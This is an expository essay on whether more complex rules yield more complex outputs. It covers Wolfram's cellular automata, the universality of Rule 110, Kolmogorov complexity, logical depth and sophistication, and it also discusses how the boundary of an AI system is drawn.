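# System complexity, output complexity, and arguments about what AI can do

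## What counts as the system, its rule and its output

Researchers in the theory of computation study how a system's complexity relates to the complexity of its output, and mainly whether more complicated rules give more complicated outputs. Rule complexity here means the length of the shortest full description of the rule or program that a system follows. Output complexity means how complicated the output is by some measure, which has to be named each time because the common measures give different results. The physicist Stephen Wolfram, who has studied simple programs since the early 1980s, holds that once a rule passes a low threshold of complexity, complicating it further adds little to the complexity of its output. Mathematicians who measure an object by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it, can prove that a short program working alone never produces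 an object whose shortest description is long. People who argue about the limits of artificial intelligence (AI) draw on both Wolfram's view and this proof.

Most people's first guess is that complicated results need complicated causes. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram traces this guess to engineering. Engineers start from the behaviour they want and can rely only on designs whose behaviour they can foresee, so they rarely encounter a short rule with unforeseeable results. Nature is under no such restriction, so such rules can operate there. Wolfram gives no psychological evidence for this account, but in Pioneer Works' *Picture This* he recalls making the same guess himself. When he made his first picture of a program called Rule 30 on 1 June 1984, it surprised him because his intuition had been that making something complex takes a complex procedure.

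### Elementary cellular automata

Rule 30 is an elementary cellular automaton. Such an automaton consists of a row of cells, each either white (0) or black (1), and time runs in steps. At each step all the cells take new colours at once, and a cell's new colour depends on three old ones: its own and those of its left and right neighbours. Three cells with two colours each allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 arrangements, or neighbourhoods. A rule assigns a new colour to each of the eight, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Wolfram numbered them in 1983 and chose the word "elementary" because the rules are as simple as possible. To find a rule's number, one lists the neighbourhoods from 111 down to 000, writes the new colour of the middle cell under each, and reads the eight digits as a binary number. For Rule 30 the list is:

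| Neighbourhood | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New colour of middle cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The binary digits 00011110 stand for 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 30. Under this rule, if a cell and its right-hand neighbour are both white, the cell takes the colour of its left-hand neighbour. Otherwise it takes the opposite of that colour.

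Start with one black cell in an endless white row. The cell just left of the black one has the neighbourhood 001, the black cell itself has 010, and the cell to its right has 100. The table gives 1 in all three cases, and every other cell has the neighbourhood 000 and stays white, so the second row is 111. For the third row, slide a window of three cells along 0011100. The neighbourhoods are 001, 011, 111, 110 and 100, and the new colours are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 1. Two more rounds of the same work complete the first five rows:

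```
0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0
0 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 0
0 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0
1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

The left edge soon shows a regular pattern, and diagonal bands persist on that side however long the automaton runs, but the rest stays irregular. Wolfram followed the column directly below the first black cell, which begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, for a million steps. The sequence did not repeat in that span, and none of his statistical tests showed a meaningful departure from randomness. By those two measures, an eight-digit rule can produce a very complex output.

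Other rules of the same kind behave differently. Wolfram ran cellular automata from random starting rows and sorted them into four classes. In class I, almost every start leads to the same uniform state. Rule 0, for example, turns every cell white in one step. Class II automata settle into small structures that stand still or repeat. Under Rule 4, a black cell survives only between two white ones, so a random row becomes scattered black cells after one step and then stays the same. Class III patterns go on looking random. Complexity Explorer, a site with courses on complex systems, uses Rule 30 as its example. Class IV mixes order and disorder. Small structures form, move about and collide, with complicated results. Rule 110 (01101110 in binary) is in this class. In one run that Wolfram shows, the outcome becomes clear only after about 2,780 steps, and the behaviour then repeats every 240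 steps.

Wolfram first sorted rules into these classes by eye. He reports that more exact properties later matched the classes, but some rules are borderline, and the class one assigns can depend on which starting rows one tries. Wolfram's own sorting has also changed. Wolfram (1984), in *Universality and Complexity in Cellular Automata*, placed all the elementary rules, including Rule 110, in the first three classes.

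All 256 rules in this family have descriptions of the same length, since eight binary digits specify any one of them once the general scheme is in place, but their outputs differ in complexity. (Many of the rules are mirror images or colour reversals of each other, and only 88 differ in substance.) Wolfram found that, starting from a single black cell, about two-thirds of the rules produce a pattern that stays the same size for ever, and only about 14 per cent, or some 36 rules, produce anything more complicated than repetition. Of these, 24 give nested patterns, in which the same shape recurs inside itself at smaller scales, and roughly a dozen behave less regularly. Rule 22 gives a nested pattern, and its digits, 00010110, differ from those of Rule 30 in a single place.

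So rule complexity is constant across the family, while the outputs range from a blank row to apparent randomness. The length of the rule cannot explain the difference. Wolfram had already conceded in his 1984 paper that one can deduce very little about an automaton's behaviour from simple properties of its rule. None of this shows what would happen with longer rules.

### Rule, input and running time

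Some or all of the irregularity in a system's output may come from its input rather than its rule. The input is the starting state plus anything the surroundings supply during the run. Some irregularity may also build up only as the system runs.

Rule 170 shows how a system's output can depend on its input. It gives each cell the old colour of its right-hand neighbour, so the whole row shifts one place to the left at every step. If the row starts with a single black cell, the output is a single black cell travelling left. If the starting row is set by coin tosses, the sequence of colours in any column is exactly as random as the tosses, because the column copies the row. In *Three Mechanisms for Randomness*, a section of his book, Wolfram uses a similar shift to show how randomness in a starting state reappears in the output. He also describes a noisy environment that disturbs the system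 at every step. He finds both explanations unsatisfying because they place the origin of the randomness outside the system being studied. Rule 30, when started from a single black cell, has no random input to copy.

It has running time instead. Rule 30 and its starting row fit on one line, and the irregular pattern appears only as someone carries out the steps. Time alone doesn't produce such a pattern, since Rule 0 still gives a white row after a million steps.

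The standard example of complexity that comes from the surroundings is an ant walking home across a beach. Herbert Simon, an economist and computer scientist, described it in *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of his book *The Sciences of the Artificial* (third edition, 1996). The ant's path is irregular because it climbs a dune at a slant and goes round a pebble. Simon calls this irregularity "a complexity in the surface of the beach, not a complexity in the ant". The ant has a general sense of where home is and deals with each obstacle as it comes. Another small creature with the same home might follow much the same path.

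Simon meant this as an empirical hypothesis. It can be tested by asking whether a few simple properties, such as "when the slope is steep, climb at a slant", are enough to account for what the ant does on this beach and on similar ones. He called the ant simple only as a behaving system. An ant is complex at the level of its cells, but he held that those details may hardly matter to its behaviour on the sand.

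Simon then replaced "ant" with "man", which required him to move the boundary of the system. Because people carry a great store of information in memory, he proposed to count memory less as part of the person than as part of the environment to which the person adapts. Weizenbaum (1975), another computer scientist, quoted the ant passage as a prime case of scientists deliberately distorting reality and then accepting the distortion as a complete account. His criticism is fair against anyone who forgets where Simon drew the boundary. The same chess master may well be a simple system if her memory counts as part of her environment, but not if it counts as part of her.

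Dependence on input is greatest in a universal system, which can carry out any computation given a suitable input and enough time and memory. Wolfram gives the example of an ordinary computer, whose hardware stays fixed while different software sets it to different tasks. Cook proved in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata* that Rule 110 is universal, as Wolfram had conjectured in 1985. People had tended to assume that only fairly sophisticated constructions could be universal. In Rule 110, the starting row serves as the software. A particular computation has to be encoded in that row as a pattern of black and white cells, and the eight-digit rule then carries it out.

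Rule 110 leaves an all-white row unchanged, because it maps the neighbourhood 000 to 0. Universality concerns what a system could do with the right input, not what it does with the input it has or how long the right input would be. A processor, for example, needs only a few dozen kinds of basic instruction, but the software that makes it useful can be very long.

### What "the system" can mean for an AI

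A modern AI model comes out of a process called training, in which a program adjusts a large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the model predicts its training data well. After that, people put text to it (the prompt), and may connect it to tools such as a search engine. Any of the following could go by the name of "the system":

| Taken as the system | What then counts as input | Length of full description |
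|---|---|---|
| The training program alone | Training data and random starting weights | Short |
| The training program with its data | Random starting weights | Long for human writing; short for data from a simple rule, apart from any random starting states |
| The trained weights, with the code that runs them | The prompt | Long, if one lists the numbers |
| Weights, prompt and tools together | Whatever the tools return | Longer again, with no clear limit if a tool reaches the web |

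The qualification about listing the numbers matters because the weights can also be described by giving the training program, the data and the random choices together. Which description is shorter depends mostly on the data.

An experiment by Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, keeps these parts separate. They trained copies of GPT-2, an early language model, each on the output of one elementary cellular automaton. To make the data, they took a random starting row, ran the rule for 1,000 steps, and cut out random windows of 60 steps by 100 cells. The model had to predict the row either one or five steps ahead. The rule takes eight binary digits to specify, while the starting row, which must be at least as wide as the window, takes at least 100. So even with a rule this short, much of the unpredictability in the data may come from the starting row.

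Whether this is a simple system with a complex output depends on what counts as the system. It is if the system is the automaton, the rule is one like Rule 30, and output complexity is measured by how badly the pattern compresses. If the system is the trained model, it is a long list of numbers, the model's weights, and when it correctly predicts one step ahead, its output is only what the eight-digit table would have given. Zhang and colleagues note that learning the table and applying it to the current row would solve the task. The system could also be the training program together with the automaton that feeds it, in which case the system is short again and the weights are its output.

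The labels "simple" and "complex" have changed places twice, and the experiment is the same throughout.

The spread is wider for models trained on human writing. No one has an eight-digit rule for the data, so the training program is short but the program with its data is enormous. Someone who calls such a model simple because its code is short may agree on every fact with someone who calls it immensely complicated because of its weights. They could also draw the line as Simon does. If the weights count as memory, and memory counts as environment, the model is just a small fixed procedure for doing arithmetic on numbers stored elsewhere. If the model has a search tool, some of the complexity in its answers comes from the pages the search returned.

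Wherever one draws the boundary, two questions are separate: whether a more complex rule gives a more complex output, and whether a more complex output means more capability, that is, more success at specified tasks. Arguments about AI often move from one to the other, though answering one doesn't answer the other. A device that prints coin tosses has an output that nobody can expect to compress, but it is useful only for supplying random digits. A program that correctly reports whether a given number is prime succeeds at its task by printing a single digit each time.

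## Wolfram's claim that complicated rules add little

In the third chapter of *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram concluded that a system with simple enough rules only ever repeats itself. With slightly more complicated rules, nesting also appears, and anything more complex requires rules beyond some threshold, which is typically very low. Past that threshold, Wolfram holds, complicating the rules does not usually bring "any perceptible increase" in the overall complexity of the behaviour. He adds that highly complex rules still often produce very simple behaviour, so there is often no clear correlation between the complexity of a rule and that of its behaviour.

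Rule 30 shows that the threshold for complex behaviour is low. Wolfram's further claim, that more complicated rules above this threshold don't produce more complex behaviour, needs evidence.

### The systems he surveyed

Wolfram began by giving the cells a third colour. A general three-colour rule assigns a new colour to each of 3³ = 27 neighbourhoods, so there are 3²⁷ possible rules, or about 7.6 trillion. To get a set small enough to examine, he kept only the totalistic rules, in which a cell's new colour depends on the average colour of the cell and its two neighbours, not on which cell has which colour. If the colours are numbered 0, 1 and 2, the three cells add up to a whole number from 0 to 6, so each rule has seven cases and there are 3⁷ = 2,187 totalistic rules.

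Their pictures showed the same kinds of pattern as those of the elementary rules. Some patterns grew to a certain size and then repeated for ever, with periods of up to 78 steps. Others kept growing repetitively, some were nested, and some were much more complex. Wolfram took this as a first sign that the elementary rules already contain every ingredient of complex behaviour. He then looked at rules with five colours. Each of these has 13 cases, and there are more than 1.2 billion of them, but the overall forms of behaviour still changed little.

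All of these are cellular automata, and the result might have depended on their special features, so Wolfram chose other systems that lack them. A mobile automaton has a single active cell, so complexity in its output can't come from updating all the cells at once. A substitution system replaces each element of a string with a block of elements, and the string has no rigid grid. Wolfram reports that every type of system in the chapter could produce very much the same kind of complexity.

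Turing machines give the clearest counts. A Turing machine has a tape, which is a line of coloured cells, and a head that sits on one cell and is in one of several states. At each step, the rule determines the colour to write, the direction to move and the next state from the head's current state and the colour of its cell. Wolfram found only repetition and nesting among the 4,096 machines with two states and two colours. He found the same among all 2,985,984 machines with three states and two colours when he started them on a blank tape. With four states, according to Wolfram, about five machines in every million produce patterns that look random in many respects. With more than four states, he found that apparent randomness became slightly more common but almost nothing else changed.

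| Family | Number of rules | Binary digits needed to pick one | Most complex behaviour Wolfram found from a simple start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-colour totalistic automata | 16 | 4 | Nesting |
| Elementary automata | 256 | 8 | Apparent randomness, interacting structures |
| Three-colour totalistic automata | 2,187 | about 11 | No fundamentally new behaviour |
| Turing machines, 2 states, 2 colours | 4,096 | 12 | Nesting |
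| Turing machines, 3 states, 2 colours | 2,985,984 | about 22 | Nesting |
| Turing machines, 4 states, 2 colours | about 4.3 billion | 32 | Apparent randomness, in about 5 per million |

The table's digit counts come from the number of possible rules, since picking one of N rules takes log₂ N binary digits. Eight digits are enough for complex behaviour in a cellular automaton, while 22 are not enough in a Turing machine that starts on a blank tape. So the threshold is low in each family but differs between them. The counts leave out the general scheme for applying the rules, and updating a whole row at once does more in each step than moving one head.

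The threshold also depends on the starting row. Rule 22 is one of the sixteen two-colour totalistic rules, in which Wolfram saw nothing more complex than nested patterns. In *Asymptotic Behaviour and Ratios of Complexity in Cellular Automata*, Zenil (2013) ran Rule 22 from fifty short starting patterns. The output stayed regular for 28 of them and came to look random for the rest, and the random-looking share grew with longer starting patterns.

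### Judging by eye

Wolfram did these experiments mostly in 1992 and judged them largely by looking at pictures. Scientists had tended to consider numerical summaries more scientific, but Wolfram says he could not have found most of the phenomena without pictures that show every element. The largest searches had too many cases for anyone to look at them all, so Wolfram had a network of computers email him when they found something interesting. He must therefore have programmed some test of what was interesting.

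Pictures are good for finding unexpected behaviour, but they are a poor way to establish that complexity has stopped increasing, because a picture that already looks random can hardly look more so. The output of Rule 30 looks much like a page of coin tosses, although Rule 30 can be described in one line and the coin tosses can be described only by listing every toss. Wolfram may therefore have seen complexity level off partly because the eye cannot distinguish further increases.

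Zenil replaced the eye with compression software. He ran each rule for 50 steps from 20 starting patterns and counted it as complex if at least one of the resulting pictures failed to shrink to half its size. Among two-colour totalistic rules, 6 of 16 counted as complex when the new colour depended on three cells, and 78 per cent did when it depended on fourteen. For general two-colour rules he used a different estimate, based on how often small programs produce each small block of the picture. By that estimate the complex share was 14 per cent of the 256 elementary rules, 32 per cent of the rules that look at four cells, 52 per cent at five and about 80 per cent at six. (The last two figures come from samples of 10,000 rules.)

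Longer rules, then, produce complex behaviour more often. Norman Packard and Wolfram had reported preliminary signs of this in 1985. The finding makes "no clear correlation" too strong as a description of whole families of rules, but it doesn't refute the claim of a plateau, which is about how complex behaviour gets, not how many rules produce it. Zenil's compression test can't confirm the plateau either. His ratio can't exceed 1, and Rule 30, which has eight digits, already scores 1.00, so a longer rule couldn't score higher even if its behaviour were more complex.

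### How Rule 110 computes

Computation theory offers a better reason to expect a ceiling. If an eight-digit rule is universal, it can compute anything a longer rule can. Wolfram himself argues that knowing Rule 110 is universal leads one to suspect that the threshold of universality is very easy to reach, and that beyond the very simplest rules, behaviour quickly becomes as complex as it will ever be.

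Cook's proof uses gliders, which are small patterns that keep their shape while they travel along the row. He used them to imitate a device called a cyclic tag system, which, according to *Computation and Universality* (2013), he designed to suit Rule 110, where packages of gliders have to share a single line and collide many times over. A cyclic tag system has a string of binary digits, the data, and a fixed list of further strings, the productions, which it uses in rotation. At each step it deletes the first digit of the data. If that digit was 1, it adds the current production to the end, and if it was 0, it adds nothing. Then it moves on to the next production, and it halts if the data run out. *Computability and Tiling Problems* (2023) gives an example with the productions 101, 110 and 10 and the data 11, which begins like this:

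| Data | Current production | First digit | New data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 101 | 1 | 1101 |
| 1101 | 110 | 1 | 101110 |
| 101110 | 10 | 1 | 0111010 |
| 0111010 | 101 | 0 | 111010 |

This is enough for universal computation, because one can translate a universal Turing machine into an older kind of tag system, which goes back to the logician Emil Post, and translate that into a cyclic one. Cook still had to build cyclic tag systems out of gliders.

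His starting row has three parts. A central pattern holds the data. A repeating pattern on the right sends in the productions again and again, as groups of gliders, and a repeating pattern on the left sends in gliders that fix newly added digits in place. When a production reaches the front of the data, the collisions let it pass through to the far end if the digit there is a 1 and destroy it if the digit is a 0. The construction depends on exact spacing. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) points out that it works only for tag systems and starting rows that meet certain conditions. For example, the length of every production must be a multiple of six, which one can arrange by putting five filler symbols after each symbol. Cook's *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (2009) supplies an explicit compiler that converts any Turing machine into a starting row.

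The proof therefore covers Rule 110 when it starts from a prepared row with patterns that repeat forever on both sides, but not when it starts from a single black cell.

Rule 110 also yields a very small universal Turing machine, with two states and five symbols. Wolfram conjectured that two states and three symbols would be enough. His candidate machine's rule has only six entries. For instance, when the head is in state A and reads 0, it writes 1, moves right and enters state B. In May 2007 he offered $25,000 for a proof or disproof that the machine was universal, and in October his company announced that Alex Smith, a student at the University of Birmingham, had won by proving that it was.

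Two mathematicians soon raised doubts. Martin Davis, who sat on the prize committee, wrote that as far as he knew no member had judged whether the proof was valid. Vaughan Pratt objected that similar techniques would make a linear bounded automaton universal, which contradicts a known theorem. (A linear bounded automaton is a Turing machine whose tape is no longer than a fixed multiple of its input.) Smith replied that someone would have to keep restarting such an automaton by hand, whereas his construction restarts the machine automatically. *Complex Systems*, a journal that Wolfram founded, published the proof in 2020.

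Part of the dispute is over what "universal" should mean. On the usual definition, a Turing machine starts with a finite input and halts when it has finished. Wolfram's machine never halts, and Smith's proof needs an infinite starting tape that does not repeat. Such a tape could in principle already contain the answers. Smith addressed this by showing that the procedure that writes the tape is not universal, so it can't be doing the computing. Wolfram's machine doesn't meet the usual definition, but people who accept such tapes can call it the smallest universal Turing machine.

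### What moves into the starting row

A milder form of the same worry applies to every very small universal system. *Complexity Analysis in Cyclic Tag System Emulated by Rule 110* (2013) notes that a cellular automaton has no memory apart from its cells, so all the information a computation needs has to be in its row of cells.

Suppose someone wants Rule 110 to imitate a five-colour totalistic automaton. There are about 1.2 billion of these, and each needs a different starting row if the result is always read in the same way. The row therefore has to specify one rule out of 1.2 billion, which takes about 30 binary digits for a typical rule, the same as writing out the five-colour rule itself. In practice the row is far longer, because each symbol takes a whole group of gliders. The description that seemed unnecessary in the rule is still needed in the starting row, where it takes more space.

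The computer scientist Scott Aaronson presses this point in *Book Review on A New Kind of Science*. Cook's construction requires encoding the Turing machine on the input in an extremely complicated way, and all the tiny universal machines known when he wrote had the same drawback. Aaronson would be impressed by an extremely short program that solved a problem of interest, such as multiplying matrices, with the input written in a standard way, but he says Wolfram never comes close to giving an example. Without one, restricting the search to very short programs replaces a hopeless search among programs with a hopeless search among encodings.

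Cook's compiler addresses part of this, since it finds the encoding mechanically. But it needs a Turing machine to convert, and someone must first design that machine for the job. So an eight-digit rule can multiply matrices only if the row contains a method for doing so.

So universality sets a limit on what a rule can do when it can start from any row. Wolfram's survey was mostly about what rules do from very simple starting rows. Cook's theorem sets no limit for those, so the evidence that complicated rules add little there is still Wolfram's pictures.

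### The Principle of Computational Equivalence

Wolfram joins the two kinds of evidence in his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that almost all processes that are not obviously simple amount to computations of equal sophistication. *Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence*, a critical essay, notes that he never stated the principle formally. The essay doesn't treat this as a flaw, because computer scientists also use only words to state the Church–Turing thesis, that a Turing machine can compute whatever any step-by-step procedure can. Aaronson reads the principle as adding two claims to that thesis, that universality is everywhere in nature and that any sufficiently complex system has it without being engineered to.

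Only a small part of this is a theorem. Cook proved that Rule 110 is universal, and any universal system can, by definition, imitate any other. Other parts are observations: complex-looking behaviour turns up in many kinds of system with short rules, and it looks much the same when the rules are longer. The rest is conjecture, including the step from "looks complex" to "is universal". Wolfram strongly suspects that every class IV cellular automaton is universal, but has not proved it. He also concedes that people know of fairly few universal systems, and that Rule 30, his best-known example of complexity from a simple rule, is not yet among them. The principle is therefore unproved for Rule 30, and he mentions the possible objection that the rule is too random for anyone to harness.

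A more technical objection comes from mathematical logic. The principle holds that almost every process is either obviously simple or universal. In the late 1950s logicians constructed systems that are neither, which have what they call intermediate degrees. Such a system isn't simple, because no finite computation can answer every question about its eventual output, but it isn't universal either, because its output isn't flexible enough to imitate every other system.

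Wolfram answers that all the known examples have very intricate rules. He adds that in each of them the logician has singled out one part of the behaviour as the output, and almost everything else the system does is universal. This is a fair answer for the known examples, but it doesn't show that a short rule of intermediate degree is impossible, and nobody has a proof either way. Because the principle includes the word "almost", a few exceptions wouldn't refute it. But Wolfram gives no method for counting processes, so it is hard to say how many would.

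Even if every complex-looking system were universal, it would not follow that their behavior is equally complex. Rule 110 is universal, but when it starts from a row of only white cells, every later row is white too.

### The reviews by Shalizi and Aaronson

The statistician Cosma Shalizi makes a similar point in *A Rare Blend of Monster Raving Egomania and Utter Batshit Insanity*, the most hostile of the well-known reviews. He accepts that one universal computer is equivalent to another, but denies that this makes Rule 110 as complex as anything in the universe. He also objects that Wolfram took credit for Cook's result, which Cook produced while working for him. Shalizi discloses that lawyers for Wolfram's company once threatened to sue him and his co-authors for citing Cook's proof, and he calls his own judgements accurate but not disinterested.

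Shalizi's main complaint about the science is that Wolfram gives no quantitative measure of complexity. In his account, Wolfram counts something as complex if it is visually interesting and passes standard tests for randomness. Shalizi objects that being visually interesting is as much a fact about Wolfram, or about human eyesight, as about the object, and that passing the tests just means the object's Kolmogorov complexity is not too low. This last claim is too strong, because the conclusion requires an object to pass every test that a computer could run, and a standard set contains only a few. The million digits that Wolfram took from Rule 30 passed his tests even though a very short program prints them.

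His wider complaint is sound, because "no perceptible increase" has no definite meaning until someone says what is supposed to increase. In Wolfram's favor, measurement has since confirmed much of his sorting by eye. Zenil used compression scores to place 18 of the 88 essentially different elementary rules in a complex group. The group includes all of Wolfram's class III and IV rules, along with a few, such as Rule 73, that Wolfram had placed in class II. This support is weaker than it looks, because Zenil set his cut-offs to reproduce the classes. Shalizi calls Wolfram's classes basically worthless for understanding what cellular automata do, while *Cellular Automata* (2026), a survey of the field, acknowledges that they are not a theorem but describes them as robust in practice.

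Both reviewers also deny that the central idea was new. Shalizi traces the study of simple rules with complex results to Turing, Kolmogorov and Post, and cites Simon's *The Sciences of the Artificial* and John Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton with very short rules. Aaronson says that amateur and professional programmers knew the phenomenon well. *A Computation in a Cellular Automaton Collider Rule 110* (2016) also lists successive simplifications of universal automata, from Edgar Codd's in 1968 to Cook's in 1998. Franklin, in the friendlier *Book review*, agrees that people had known isolated examples for centuries, but regards the general idea as distinctive and true. These precedents show that simple rules can have complex results, but not that complicated rules add little, which is the claim Wolfram needed a survey to support.

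Aaronson's other criticism is that the principle, as Wolfram states it, does not account for efficiency. Two universal systems can compute the same things, but one may take vastly longer. When Aaronson wrote, the known ways of imitating a Turing machine with a tag system were exponentially slow, meaning that the number of steps could multiply with each step of the original machine. Cook's proof relied on tag systems, so its method for imitating a Turing machine with Rule 110 was exponentially slow too. Cook reports that Turlough Neary and Damien Woods later showed that the imitation needs only polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the original number.

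That result answers the objection about slowness but not a second argument in Aaronson's review, which concerns the problem of determining whether some suitable starting row leads to a given final row. Wolfram suspected that this problem would be NP-complete (as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions are quick to check) even for quite simple automata. Aaronson showed that nearly all cases are easy for Rule 110 if the number of steps is fixed in advance and grows only polynomially with the length of the row.

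Wolfram bases his argument on counting the possible rows. A row of n cells has 2ⁿ possible colourings, and each leads to exactly one finishing row after the given number of steps. There are also 2ⁿ finishing rows, so on average each has one starting row. A few have a great many and a large number may have none, but for most finishing rows one can work backwards step by step, keep a list of every possible earlier row, and check the short list that results. The search may still be very hard for some finishing rows, as the universality of Rule 110 gives reason to expect, but a finishing row picked at random is very unlikely to be one of them.

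## How the answer depends on the measure of complexity

The output of Rule 30 is about as complex as a record of coin tosses when judged by Wolfram's pictures or Zenil's compression scores, but it is one of the simplest patterns of its size by Kolmogorov complexity. The results differ because the eye and the compression software miss regularities that are too hard to find, while Kolmogorov complexity counts them however well hidden they are.

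### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in binary digits (bits) of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. A string of a million ones has a low K, because a short loop can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a K close to a million, because the tosses follow no pattern and the program has to contain the record itself. K(x) doesn't depend on running time, so the shortest program counts even if it takes a billion years to print x.

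The value of K depends on the programming language, but only by at most a fixed amount. We can convert a string's shortest program in one language into a program in another by putting an interpreter for the first language in front of it. The two values of K therefore differ by no more than the length of an interpreter, which is the same for every string. This is why statements about K usually hold "up to a constant" and mean little for very short strings.

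No program can compute K for every string. Such a program would have to test every shorter program, and some of those run forever, with no general way to tell that they will never print x. Compression software gives an upper limit on K, since the compressed file together with the decompressor is a program that prints the original. It gives no lower limit, so a picture that no standard compressor can shrink may still have a very low K.

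### What a rule can add to its input

Take any system that follows its rule without chance. Someone can write a program, the simulator, that reads a description of a rule, a starting state and a number of steps, carries out the steps and prints the result. The simulator followed by the shortest descriptions of those three things is then a program for the output. The shortest program can't be longer than this one, so:

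K(output) ≤ K(rule) + K(input) + K(number of steps) + c

The constant c covers the simulator, and it is the same for every rule, input and number of steps. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give the general form in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, which is K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c for any computable function f.

Suppose Rule 30 starts from one black cell and runs for a million steps. The pattern can spread by one cell on each side per step, so the final row has 2,000,001 cells. Specifying the rule takes 8 bits. Specifying the number of steps takes 20 bits, plus about a dozen to mark where the number ends. The single black cell adds only a constant. Apart from the simulator, about 40 bits specify the whole row. Even if the simulator took 10,000 bits, the full description would be only about 0.5% as long as the row.

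After a billion steps the row has two billion and one cells, but the step count adds only ten digits to the row's description. The complexity of the row can therefore grow only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of steps.

When the starting row is random, most of the information in the output comes from the input. A random row of n cells takes about n bits to describe, and running Rule 30 can add only the few bits needed to describe the rule, plus the bits needed to describe the number of steps. Rule 30 can also keep the information or lose some of it, while Rule 0 loses all of it in one step.

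The inequality sets only an upper limit on K. A rule with a million entries may turn every cell white, so a long program can have the simplest possible output. This agrees with Wolfram's observation that very complicated rules often behave simply, and the inequality is also compatible with his claim that complexity levels off above a low threshold. Lengthening a rule from 8 bits to 1,000 raises the limit on K by about 1,000 bits, but in a picture of two million cells that difference would be too small to see or to detect with a compression program.

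The choice of when to stop a program also counts as information. A short program that prints every binary string in order will eventually print the text of any given novel. To get only the novel from this program, someone has to specify the step at which it appears, and for a typical text that number is about as long as the text itself. So the fact that a simple program generates every book doesn't make any particular book simple.

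### How many outputs short programs can reach

There are 2ᵏ programs of exactly k bits and fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ programs of at most k bits. Each program prints at most one output, and there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. Programs of up to 900 bits can therefore print fewer than one in 2⁹⁹ of the strings that are 1,000 bits long. At any length, fewer than one string in a thousand has a program even 11 bits shorter than the string itself.

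From a single black cell, the 256 elementary automata can produce at most 256 different rows at the millionth step, out of 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰¹ possible rows. Eight bits are enough to specify a rule that produces a complicated-looking row, but a particular row chosen without regard to these rules will almost certainly not be among the 256. Universality doesn't remove this obstacle, because the starting row then has to contain the missing information.

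The counting argument shows that most outputs have no short program, but it doesn't show that this is true of most useful outputs. The first million digits of π and a table of primes are both useful, and both have short programs. Counting can't show whether some other useful output is also one of these rare exceptions.

### Logical depth

Kolmogorov complexity is highest for coin tosses, which few people would call interesting. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, illustrate the problem with cream poured into coffee. Separate layers and a uniform mixture are both easy to describe, but the state in between, with tendrils of cream, is harder. They simulated the mixing on a grid and estimated the Kolmogorov complexity of a smoothed version of each state, which leaves out the positions of individual particles. When the particles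 interacted, this quantity rose and then fell, and its peak was comparable to the width of the simulated cup. When the particles didn't interact, it provably never became large.

This measure depends on how one smooths the picture, but logical depth, a measure proposed by the physicist Charles Bennett, does not. The logical depth of a string is the running time of the fastest program that prints it and is at most a few bits longer than the shortest such program. The definition allows the extra bits because a slightly longer program can be enormously faster. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) quotes Bennett's description of deep structures as "superficially random but subtly redundant".

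A row of zeros is shallow because a short loop prints it quickly. A record of coin tosses is shallow too, because its shortest program contains the record and just copies it out. A string is deep only if it has a short description that takes a long computation to unpack. Bennett thought that organised information, such as the sequence of bases in DNA, was deep, and that its most probable explanation was an extremely long process of evolution.

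By this measure, running a short rule can add a lot of complexity. To reach the millionth row of Rule 30, the obvious program updates 3 + 5 + 7 + … + 2,000,001 cells, or about a trillion. Printing a row of zeros of the same length takes about two million operations. If no equally short program is much faster, the Rule 30 row has a depth of about a trillion updates. No one knows whether a much faster program of that length exists.

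However, according to Bennett's slow growth law, as *Feasible Depth* states it, no fast process can turn a shallow sequence into a deep one. In the simplest case, a short, fast program turns x into y, and another short program can recover x from y. Then x and y have nearly the same Kolmogorov complexity. If x is shallow, some near-shortest program for x prints it quickly. Running that program and then the one that turns x into y also produces y quickly, and the two together are a near-shortest program for y, so y is shallow too.

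In the general case, a process that discards information might happen to leave a deep string behind, so *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) describes the law for strings as a statement about what is very unlikely. According to *On the polynomial depth of various sets of random strings* (2010), Bennett proved the law for infinite sequences under truth-table reductions, which are procedures that finish on every input sequence. *Bridging Computational Notions of Depth* (2024) gives a more direct proof.

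If output complexity means depth, the law implies that a rule's running time matters more than its length in determining whether its output is complicated. A long rule can produce a deep output quickly only if it already contains the results of a long computation.

Depth has weaknesses as a measure of complexity. Aaronson and colleagues point out that nobody has a good way to estimate it. They also object that short, fast programs such as Conway's Game of Life soon make patterns that most people would call complex, so long running times aren't necessary for complexity. Long running times aren't sufficient either. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* gives the example of a row of n zeros, which is deep if n is deep, though its depth is always low for its length.

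### Sophistication

Another way to exclude coin tosses is to divide a description into structure and noise and count only the structure. The idea goes back to Kolmogorov, and Koppel later named it sophistication. A model for a string x is a set of strings that contains x. One can describe x by describing the set and then specifying which member x is, which takes log₂ n bits if the set has n members. For some sets, this two-part description is about as short as the shortest program for x. The sophistication of x is the length of the shortest description of any such set.

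For a string of coin tosses, the model can be the set of all strings of the same length. This set has a very short description, and the rest of the information in the string is noise. For a row of zeros, the model can be the set that contains only that row, which is also easy to describe. Both strings therefore have low sophistication.

The millionth row of Rule 30 has low sophistication because a short program can generate it. For any string x, the set that contains only x can serve as a model, so sophistication can't exceed the string's Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), by more than a constant. Unlike logical depth, sophistication therefore can't become high just because a short program runs for a long time.

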